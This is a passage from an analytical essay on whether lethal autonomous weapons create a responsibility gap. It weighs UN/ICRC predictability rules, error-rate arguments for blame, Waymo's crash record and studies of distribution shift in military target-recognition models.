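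The same draft lists several ways to meet this standard. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. They should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. They should also test it in realistic simulations and review any change that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

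The draft lists legal reviews among the things states "should" do. In *Box IV*, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group that Article 36 already legally requires them.

By July 2026 the group's draft report went further, with a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability alongside the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep both the requirement and the ban, arguing that together they put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

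The ICRC wants limits beyond predictability, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It argues that other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

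The chair circulated a revised draft (UN, 2026), so the July wording may not be final. The group adopted its report on 4 September (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

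In November the convention's member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but they did decide to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

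### Does the rule answer the premise?

A rule that weapons must be predictable does not show that they are, just as a speed limit does not show how fast people drive. The Geneva drafts are even some evidence that weapons may not be predictable, because diplomats would have little reason to ban weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, or to forbid weapons from rewriting their own missions, if they thought that nobody could build them or would want to.

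Defenders of the dilemma can accept this, because they need only claim that whoever fields an unpredictable weapon is to blame, and that claim does not depend on a treaty. An armed group that straps explosives to an untested targeting drone and releases it over a town acts recklessly, whatever treaties it has or hasn't signed.

The harder case is a weapon that everyone believes is predictable. Its makers test it competently, the lawyers approve it, and the commander uses it only where the test results support its use. It then does something that none of the tests revealed. A ban on unpredictable weapons works only if people can recognise them, and in this case nobody did. Passing the tests shows only that the testers had good evidence about the weapon, yet the dilemma treats its behaviour as foreseeable because it passed.

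The Pentagon evidently expected that some approved weapons would still surprise their users. Its directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". Approval therefore establishes a degree of confidence about failure rates, which falls well short of predicting each act.

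One reply is that a deployer can anticipate a weapon's effects without predicting its choices. Wood describes an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a narrow area and a short time. Artillery crews shell trenches without making a fresh judgement about each soldier, and he thinks the autonomous system arguably needs no closer supervision. Even a badly flawed model cannot kill civilians if there are none for miles. I find this the most convincing part of the case for the existing rules because it does not require anyone to understand the model.

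Limiting time and area works much better for civilians than for soldiers, however. The men in the trench may try to surrender, and no such limit prevents the weapon from shooting them when they do. Sparrow's example of the bombed column is such a case, and the ICRC's doubts about weapons that target people are strongest in these cases.

The other side of the dilemma has a weakness too, because breaking a rule does not make someone to blame for everything that follows. Suppose a programme manager skips the required cybersecurity tests, and the weapon later kills prisoners because its training images included few people with their hands up. He is to blame for skipping the tests, but they would not have revealed the flaw, and no hacker was involved. To blame him for the killings, one would have to show that the tests he skipped might have prevented them.

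## The case that a known error rate is foresight enough

Tests of a weapon usually reveal some errors, so a commander who reads the results learns that it will sometimes strike the wrong target. Some philosophers grant that nobody can predict what an autonomous weapon will do in a particular engagement, but think that knowing it will sometimes err is enough foresight for blame.

The obvious comparison is with artillery. Shells fired from the same gun at the same setting scatter around the aiming point, and no gunner can predict which will fall short. An officer who shells a trench beside an occupied school still knows that a shell may hit the school, and can work out roughly how likely that is. If one kills a pupil, it would be absurd for him to plead that he could not have known which shell would do it. He might plead that destroying the trench was worth the risk, but he would then be admitting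 that he knew about the risk.

Sparrow accepts this argument for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and resists it only for machines that choose their targets in some fuller sense. So he and its defenders may nearly agree about most weapons that armies could field soon.

The comparison with artillery does make the deployer's job look easier than it is. An artillery officer knows how often his shells go astray and roughly where they land, and most miss by only a little, so he can keep his fire a safe distance from the school. A weapon that recognises its own targets can err anywhere in its area that something resembles a target, so its deployer may know how often it errs but not where.

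### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to show that even less foresight is enough. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button, after which the robots work until they have built a car or failed to. He then argues that Sparrow's commander could have left the weapon switched off and knew that it would operate on its own once he activated it, so errors were "at the very least foreseeable". He adds that activating it was the last human decision that contributed to the death.

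However, Calderonio describes a second version of the factory, in which the robots find that a part is missing and, instead of halting, improvise a substitute and build a car that differs from the design. If that car hurts someone, he says, holding the person who pressed the button entirely responsible "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor control what the robots did. It is hard to see why the commander should be held more responsible than the factory worker, since both knew that the machine would act on its own and could have guessed that something might go wrong. Calderonio claims only that his argument may help to narrow the responsibility gap.

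Like Galliott's standard for designers, this one is too easy to meet, because any machine might go wrong. To decide what to guard against, a commander needs to know what kinds of mistakes the weapon makes and how often.

### Tolerable error

Simpson and Müller build their account around such figures. They begin with Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers, and agree that children sometimes cause deaths for which nobody is fully responsible. When two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, this was such a death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children they abducted in central Africa, because they armed the children and led them into actions where unjust killings were the probable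 result. The cases differ largely in what the adults could expect. An adult who gives a learner driver the keys and lets him drive off alone is negligent for a similar reason.

They then introduce a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be, given how much harm its failures would do, who would bear that harm and what preventing the failures would cost. For a bridge, it might cover temperatures from −20°C to +50°C and vehicles of up to five tons. If the bridge collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is responsible, but if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. For some products the tolerance level is a maximum failure rate. In their mefloquine example, they suppose that no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate.

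For autonomous weapons, governments would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was set. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Suppose everyone does their part, and the permitted weapon still attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Simpson and Müller think nobody would be to blame for those deaths. The victims had a right not to be killed, and killing them infringed it. But the deployer did not violate that right, just as someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a worker to save five others does not violate the worker's right.

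They therefore only partly support anyone who hopes that a known error rate will always leave somebody to blame. They deny Sparrow's responsibility gap but accept what they call a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap", in which people foresaw such deaths and are not to blame for them. The deployer in this gap knew the risk and escapes blame because it was worth taking, whereas Scherer's lieutenant in Sana'a escapes blame because he could not have known. An officer who kills a civilian while lawfully shelling a trench may be in the same position as the deployer, so this gap has existed for about as long as artillery and does not depend on a weapon being unpredictable.

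Simpson and Müller set two conditions for the risk to be acceptable. The weapon must put enemy civilians in less danger than an all-human army would, and the danger must be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam above a village that often floods. The dam adds the danger of a collapse but makes the villagers safer overall. Critics might object that enemy civilians never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from it, while the army that sends the weapon spares its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians do gain, because the alternative is an attack by human soldiers, who also kill civilians.

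That answer needs two error rates, one for the weapon and one for the soldiers it replaces. They call it a "deep and difficult question" which rate would be higher, and the justification can't work until someone answers it.

### A rate of one in 200

Suppose an autonomous weapon meant to destroy military vehicles strikes a protected object, such as an ambulance or a clinic, on average once in every 200 engagements. A commander plans a campaign of 400 engagements, so the expected number of wrongful strikes is 400 × 1/200 = 2. If each engagement carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − (199/200)^400, or about 87%, and the chance of more than five is under 2%.

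The commander can predict that the weapon will probably hit a protected object, such as an ambulance, during the campaign, even though he cannot predict which engagement will go wrong. He can weigh that risk before using the weapon. If human crews would have hit a protected object once in 50 engagements, or about eight times over the same campaign, he has a strong case for using it.

The 87% depends on the engagements being independent, which they may not be. Suppose the weapon is flawless except in dust storms, when every strike goes wrong, and that there is a storm one day in 200. With 20 engagements a day for 20 days, the expected number of wrongful strikes is still two. But there is a 90% chance of no wrongful strikes, and if a storm comes there will probably be 20 in a single day. A commander who knows only the figure of one in 200 can't tell which of these weapons he has. If he knows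 about the dust, he can keep the weapon on the ground during storms and expect no wrongful strikes.

### The same weapon in a new town

Now the army moves the weapon to a town where the vehicles and streets look different from those in the tests, and the true error rate there is one in ten. In 400 engagements, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 40, and anything from about 28 to 52 would be unsurprising.

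The commander still foresaw the kind of harm, because he knew that the weapon sometimes hits ambulances and clinics. But he did not foresee how many it would hit, and his justification depended on that number. He thought he was choosing two wrongful strikes over the eight that human crews would have caused, when he was really choosing 40.

If foreseeing the kind of harm were always enough for blame, he would be to blame for all 40 strikes. That seems too harsh if he had good evidence for an error rate of one in 200 and no reason to think the town was different. A doctor who prescribes a drug knowing that one patient in 1,000 will hallucinate is not to blame if a contaminated batch makes one in 50 hallucinate, even though she foresaw hallucinations. If he did have reason to think the town was different, he is to blame for not asking whether that rate still applied.

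The commander also shouldn't remain ignorant of the true error rate for long. If it is one in ten, there is about a 61% chance of two or more wrongful strikes in the first 20 engagements. At one in 200, the chance would be less than half a percent. So a commander who hears of two such strikes that early has strong evidence that something is wrong. If he carries on, he should expect about 38 more in the remaining 380 engagements, and he can no longer say he did not know. This assumes that somebody checks what the weapon hit and tells him.

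### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the kind of record a careful deployer would want. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together these figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,025 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so other drivers may have caused many of them. The company can still predict about seven injury crashes in another ten million miles under similar conditions, though it can't predict which streets they will happen on.

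Even a good average can be a poor guide to a particular place. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by an American road safety institute, covers about 50 million earlier driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Some of this variation comes from differences between human drivers in each city. Still, anyone who used the Phoenix result to predict San Francisco's would have expected a reduction more than twice as large as the actual one.

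On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A count of injury crashes excludes such incidents, however many miles it covers, so the excellent overall figure did not reflect them.

Waymo had other evidence that its cars might enter construction zones. Sataua reports that similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures, and that Waymo had paused its freeway rides and gradually resumed them from late July. ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure* reports that the company has recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 entries into highway construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the software had sometimes prioritised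 avoiding other hazards and sometimes failed to recognise the zone. On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways. If one of them had killed a road worker that month, Waymo could not have said that nobody expected a car to enter a construction zone, though it might reasonably have said so before the earlier incidents.

Two points carry over to weapons fairly directly. A good record of avoiding one kind of harm is weak evidence about another. For example, a weapon that almost never hits a civilian car may have no record with soldiers who are trying to surrender. And once a particular mistake has happened several times, the people in charge can foresee it, even if nobody can explain it.

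Much of the robotaxi evidence does not carry over to weapons. Waymo drives in the same cities every day, and the law requires it to report crashes. Even so, IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other driverless company published its mileage. An army usually knows how many strikes it has ordered, but it may not be able to count the errors, because it may never learn who died in a building on the enemy's side of the line. An enemy also has every reason to disguise a tank as something else, whereas drivers don't normally try to fool robotaxis. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles when the software keeps changing. The same problem would arise in a war, where the enemy would be making changes too.

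The comparison with human performance is also weaker for weapons. A regulator can compare Waymo's cars with billions of miles of human driving. Nobody has comparable figures for how often soldiers strike protected objects in a particular kind of town, so a commander may not know whether the weapon is better than the crews it replaces.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some philosophers propose that people accept responsibility even for what nobody could have predicted. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) suggests a "blank check", in which someone of high military or political standing agrees to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if nothing else connects that person with the harm. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski, 2023) discusses a later version, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's "moral gambit", in which the people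 who design, develop and use an autonomous weapon knowingly and willingly accept responsibility in advance for its unpredictable actions as well as its intended ones. On this view, they should also understand how the weapon works, and institutions should audit its use and investigate mistakes.

Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. The limit is sensible because whoever takes the gambit with a lethal weapon also risks other people's lives. But it means the proposal does not cover the killings that the responsibility gap argument is mostly about.

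The gambit also relies on consent rather than foresight, since it grants that some of the weapon's actions will be unpredictable. Whether consent makes blame fair depends on what the person knew when giving it. An officer who accepts responsibility for a weapon that he reasonably believes errs once in 200 engagements has accepted about two wrongful strikes in 400, but it is much less clear that he has accepted 40. If he knows that nobody has measured the error rate and accepts anyway, he is to blame for recklessness, and would be even without the agreement.

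Chomanski's objection is more practical. He doubts that armies would hold anyone to the bargain. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, along with seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If nobody faced consequences when people controlled the drone, it is hard to expect more when a machine picks the target. Chomanski cites Amnesty International, which argued in a report that American commanders decide whether cases go to trial and have little reason to push investigations of their own units.

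Chomanski also worries that if armies did enforce the bargain, officers who feared blame might leave an autonomous weapon unused when it would have saved innocent lives. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration face a similar incentive, because they get blamed for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for delaying a good one. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

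Neither objection shows that it would be unfair to blame the officers, so neither supports the premise of unpredictability. But the first is a problem for anyone relying on error rates, because an army that does not investigate its mistakes will not learn how often they happen, and its commanders will go on quoting the figure from the tests.

### Blame for the risk and blame for the killing

Even if the error rate is known and does not change, a defender of the responsibility gap can object that foreseeing some deaths is not the same as being to blame for particular ones. Imagine two commanders who each order 400 engagements with the same weapon, for the same reasons, knowing that it has an error rate of one in 200. By luck, the first commander's weapon hits nothing protected, while the second's destroys an ambulance with four people in it. The commanders knew the same things and made the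 same decision, so they seem equally to blame. But only the second has any deaths to answer for. If they are equally to blame, it must be for taking the risk, and then nobody is to blame for the four deaths as such, although Sparrow wanted someone to answer for them.

This puzzle, which philosophers discuss under the name of moral luck, arises with drunk drivers as much as with autonomous weapons. If one drunk driver gets home safely and another runs over a child, most people blame the second for the child's death, although he could not have foreseen which child or which street. They would also blame a man who fires into a crowd for killing whoever he hits. So ordinary blame for a death doesn't seem to require foreseeing that particular death, at least when the risk was unjustified.

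The objection is stronger when the risk was justified. The commander who expected two wrongful strikes instead of eight did nothing wrong by ordering the campaign, so it's hard to blame him for either the risk or the ambulance. Simpson and Müller accept this gap. One can fairly ask whether it is tolerable, but more foresight would not close it, because the commander already had the relevant foresight.

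People in the same army also differ in what they can foresee. A lieutenant who activates the weapon once faces a one in 200 chance of a wrongful strike and can honestly say that he did not expect one, but the commander who orders all 400 engagements can't. So if a known error rate is enough for blame, the blame will tend to fall on whoever decides how widely to use the weapon, and much less on the person who switches it on.

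### How much unpredictability the premise needs

If this position is right, the premise needs more than the fact that nobody can predict single engagements, since nobody can predict the effect of a single artillery shell or dose of mefloquine either. The error rate must also have been unforeseeable, and the mistake about it must be large enough to matter. If the weapon really errs once in 150 engagements and not once in 200, the commander should have expected between two and three wrongful strikes. He would have made the same decision, and he would have been right to, because human crews would have made eight. If the weapon errs once in ten engagements, that decision would have been wrong.

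A similar excuse applies when the weapon makes a kind of mistake that nobody had reason to look for, but only until reports of that mistake reach the decision-makers. A commander who knew that nobody had measured the error rate cannot claim that he was mistaken about it.

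## Why learned models fail in new conditions and why the failures are hard to see coming

Real recognition models can lose accuracy as abruptly as the imaginary commander's weapon, which goes from one wrongful strike in 200 engagements to one in ten when it reaches a new town. Engineers attribute such drops to distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Whether distribution shift supports a deployer's plea that he could not have known depends on how much of the change he could have expected.

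### How a target-recognition model learns

Suppose engineers want a model that identifies the type of military vehicle in a radar image. They collect a few thousand images and label each one with the vehicle's type. The model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each image, the formula produces a probability for each of the labeled types.

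A training program then calculates a loss for each image, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct type. For an image of a T-72 tank, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gave that type a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the images. Finally, the engineers measure accuracy on images they held back from training.

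The network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, because nothing in this procedure directs it to turrets or tracks. If every T-72 stood in one field and every truck in another, the network could separate them by the texture of the ground as well as by the shape of the vehicle, and the texture might be easier to learn. Researchers call relying on such a pattern shortcut learning. The held-back images usually come from the same fields, so a network that had only learned to tell the fields apart would still get an excellent score.

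### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how well a model could identify vehicles from the background alone in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. Networks now score about 99% on the usual test, MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US military released in the late 1990s. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, in training and in testing, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A modern network trained on those frames named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

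Shaya cites papers from 2004 and 2005 that had already warned, for the same reason, against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. So a developer who quotes an MSTAR score to an army today without mentioning scenery can hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. Shaya trained a network on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% in the familiar scenery to 22.8% in the new scenery. Shaya also trained and tested a network with the scenery blanked out. It reached 30.8% in the new places, so the scenery had been misleading the first network.

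However, removing the best-known shortcut by blanking out the scenery recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points. Most of the failure has other causes, which may include the strip of ground that still surrounded each vehicle.

Even a little unfamiliar scenery can dominate the overall error rate. If a share *w* of engagements takes place in new scenery, then

overall error = (1 − *w*) × error in familiar scenery + *w* × error in new scenery.

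With Shaya's figures and *w* = 0.1, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 77.2%, or about 10.6%. That is more than triple the 3.2% rate in familiar scenery, and nearly three quarters of the errors come from the tenth of engagements outside it. A deployer in this position should care much more about how often the weapon will leave familiar scenery than about whether its test error was 3% or 2%.

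### Ordinary change, changed meaning and deception

Some changes happen without anybody intending them. Snow falls, leaves come out, the drone flies lower, or the army buys a different camera. A deployer can see most of these changes but often can't tell how much each one matters to the model.

Other changes alter the right answer without altering the image. Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72s, so the same picture may show an enemy or a friend. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* gives the example of a model that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, though the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life in the countryside. The chapter seems right to blame the person who relied on the model's certification without considering the context. More images of the same behaviour would not help the model, because the fact that matters isn't in the image. The person deploying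 the weapon is usually better placed than the engineers to know that fact, at least until he releases it.

Enemies also look for changes that make the model fail. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a well-known example from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad, and a group of US Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor and touch it without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

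Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do even by 2023, and detectors have improved a great deal since, but the story still illustrates what people can foresee. Probably nobody at DARPA could have predicted the cardboard box, but anyone familiar with Marines could have predicted that they would try to trick the system. Likewise, a deployer facing a clever enemy knows that the enemy will try to fool the weapon but not how.

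### How much accuracy falls

The clearest recent numbers on drone imagery come from TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared images from three collections of drone footage. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 100 and drops when the detector misses vehicles, raises false alarms or draws its boxes in the wrong place.

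The detector scored 63.3 on held-back images from the same three collections as its training images. It scored 50.8 on a new collection that looked much like those three, and 25.6 on another that a drone had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Most of the training images were taken from 80 metres or higher.

Part of that gap may exist because some collections are harder than others. Comparing scores on the same test images before and after local training measures the shift more fairly. When the team added about a thousand real infrared images from the low-flying collection to the training data, the score on that collection rose from 25.6 to 52.3. Adding local images raised the score on the similar collection from 50.8 to 67.5. So the shift itself lowered the scores by about 27 and 17 points, respectively. An army that has images of the place it is going to can measure this loss and repair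 much of it.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on ordinary photographs but 56.8 on photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage material. Using an image-editing AI to add fake camouflage to some of the training photographs raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9. Even pasting black bars over the training photographs raised it to 62.6.

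These were close-up photographs from the ground, so the detector might do better or worse on images from a drone. It usually found the vehicle but got its type wrong. The types included the Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the Russian T-90, so such a mistake could lead to firing on one's own side.

| Study | What changed | Familiar conditions | New conditions | New conditions, after a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
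| Shaya | Scenery in radar images | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct | 30.8% (scenery blanked out) |
| Eker and colleagues | Similar drone footage, new collection | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 mAP | 67.5 (real local images) |
| Eker and colleagues | Drone flying much lower | 63.3 mAP | 25.6 mAP | 52.3 (real local images) |
| Stein and colleagues | Camouflage | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP | 69.9 (synthetic camouflage) |

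Developers who start from civilian data face a larger gap between training data and conditions of use. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of military video from France and Norway. Most of the detectors were trained on everyday photographs. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 under a lenient rule for how accurately a detector had to place a box around each object. None reached 10 under a stricter rule on small objects filmed from the air.

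Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best score on the aerial frames from 18.7 to 27.1 but lowered the best score on the ground-level frames from 29.7 to 21.9. Training that improves detection in one set of conditions can therefore worsen it in another. Some of the low scores are less serious than they look, because a detector sometimes lost marks for leaving the barrel out of the box it drew around a tank.

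### Misses and mistaken killings

This evidence shows that shifts can be large, but it is much weaker evidence that they cause unlawful killing, because a low score can come entirely from missed targets. A drone that fails to detect a tank under a net is less effective, but that failure doesn't kill anyone unlawfully. The DARPA system's errors were also all misses.

Two of the studies, by Eker and colleagues and by Liezenga and colleagues, also do not show whether a detector can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Both put all vehicles into a single class, so their detectors would treat a bus and an armoured carrier alike. Liezenga and colleagues accept that a human operator would have to judge whether a vehicle was a threat.

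One of Shaya's experiments examines gaps in the reference library, the stock of images from which a recognition system learns each type of vehicle. Real libraries have gaps because nobody has images of every vehicle from every direction. Shaya trained networks on images from two depression angles, the angles at which the radar looks down. Thirty types of vehicle had images at both angles, and ten had images at only one. Shaya then tested the networks at the angle missing for those ten.

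When the two angles were 45° apart, the networks correctly identified the ten missing types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the test angle. Adding images of most types at that angle therefore made the networks worse at recognizing the types left out. In 89.5% of cases, they misidentified a missing type as one of the thirty familiar ones. If they had been guessing at random among the 40 types, about 75% of their mistakes would have been of this kind. They seem to have learned that an image from the new angle must show one of the types they had seen from that angle.

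If the missing types included the local ambulances, a weapon like this would tend to match them to something on its list, which might consist mostly of military trucks. The networks still got the familiar types right 68.6% of the time, so a commander who checked the weapon on familiar vehicles would see decent performance and have no warning. Of all the evidence on distribution shift, this probably supports the premise of unpredictability most strongly.

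It also suggests checking whether the library contains the ambulances, buses and farm vehicles found where the weapon will be used. This precaution is obvious, so someone who never took it has a weak excuse.

### What has gone wrong in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has so far supplied little evidence, though it should be the best source, because few drones there have been using AI for long. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, which typically took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

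Most of the public evidence is testimony from people who work with the weapons. In The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), a Ukrainian captain and other technicians described AI-enhanced weapons as brittle, limited and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, developers said their software reacts differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference. Euromaidan Press, summarising a Forbes article, quotes a user who finds target acquisition especially difficult in summer. It also reports that Russia seems to have solved earlier problems with the lock-on function of its Lancet drones, so some of these weaknesses may not last.

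*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives one of the few figures on how much performance drops in the field. Drones with automatic recognition lock on to targets from up to 2 km away in optimal conditions, but from about 1 km on average in combat. A demonstration on a clear day therefore shows the weapon's best performance.

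The New York Times describes a demonstration by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, in which a drone chased a black SUV along farm roads and never lost it, however the driver turned. But the test took place in daylight at low speeds, with no power lines or trees in the way and no other traffic. A pilot had chosen the SUV, so the test did not show whether the software could pick the right vehicle itself.

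Ukraine has more than two million hours of combat footage that could be used to train models, but much of it comes from cheap analog cameras, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). Once the army buys better cameras, a model trained on this footage may receive images unlike those it learned from.

Sources disagree about whether AI handles decoys better than people do. CSIS says AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian decoys, such as fake rocket launchers, routinely fool Russian drone operators and that machine-vision algorithms are even easier to deceive. Neither gives numbers, and both may be right about different decoys. CSIS also says that recognition models need a constant supply of new battlefield data because enemies keep refining their evasion tactics. If so, a test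 in the spring may not predict how well a model will work in the autumn.

The main example of autonomous killing is now a strike on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had documented from a drone with autonomous targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that a small Nvidia computer powered the drone. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, writes that investigators found no antenna and that the software was searching for propane tanks. The drone missed the tanks, hit a wall and killed people sheltering nearby.

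This strike is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software mistook the wall for a propane tank. It seems to have selected the kind of object its makers intended and then flown badly, which makes the strike more like the case of the missile with the broken fin. Whoever sent a drone to blow up propane tanks at a city gas station could foresee that people nearby might die.

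None of these reports documents an autonomous weapon mistaking a protected object for a military one. This is only weak evidence that such errors haven't happened, because a crater rarely shows how the software classified the target, and the army that launched the drone has no reason to disclose the mistake.

### Why opacity makes the failures hard to list

An engineer who knew exactly which features a model used could work out which changes would break it. If the model relied on the shape of a turret, netting over the turret would break it, but snow on the ground would not. Nobody knows exactly which features a large neural network uses, so engineers cannot predict its failures this way.

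Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the training or the time. A network may have too many connections to check, or its makers may replace it every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. A system is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, for example because people cannot identify what its internal layers mean. Wood and Rebera think almost every model trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways.

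To show why this matters for weapons, they describe a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software controls a weapon, there may be no guard to catch the mistake. The deployer also can't prevent it by restricting where he uses the weapon, because users "may not even know what mistakes could occur, or why".

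This is a good argument, but an opaque system can still be predictable, as the warship recogniser was. Arthur Holland Michel likewise separated predictability from understandability in a 2020 report for UNIDIR, where understandability is how well people can understand why a system does what it does. Opacity leads to unpredictability only when people have no other way to find out what the system will do. In familiar conditions, they can find out by running it many times and counting the results.

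Counting errors doesn't help in unfamiliar conditions until someone has collected examples from them. But testers can still probe a network without understanding it. Shaya found the problem with scenery by erasing parts of the images, without looking inside the networks.

If a network does well on scenery alone, the scenery must contain enough information to identify the vehicle, but a network given the whole image may not use that information. More importantly, testers can only probe for shortcuts they have thought of. Background scenery is an obvious one, which researchers have suspected since 2004. A network that relied on a shortcut nobody had thought of, such as a pattern of noise from one particular camera, might pass every probe.

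Wood and Rebera argue that officers should rely on practical judgment, virtue and intuition, because no training set could contain everything that bears on whether to kill someone, and experienced people notice things they could never write down as rules. In their view, an officer with good judgment can use a system he doesn't fully understand if he knows enough about what it does.

Intuition works better as a reason for caution than as a way to foresee particular failures. It comes from experience, and most people's experience is of human mistakes, which are a poor guide to a network that can recognise a man walking but not a man somersaulting. A good officer can still sense that he is out of his depth. Wood and Rebera say that using an opaque system may be negligent if its unpredictability is likely to lead to dangerous outcomes that users can foresee, so their account doesn't excuse a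 deployer who ignored the danger.

### Are soldiers any less opaque?

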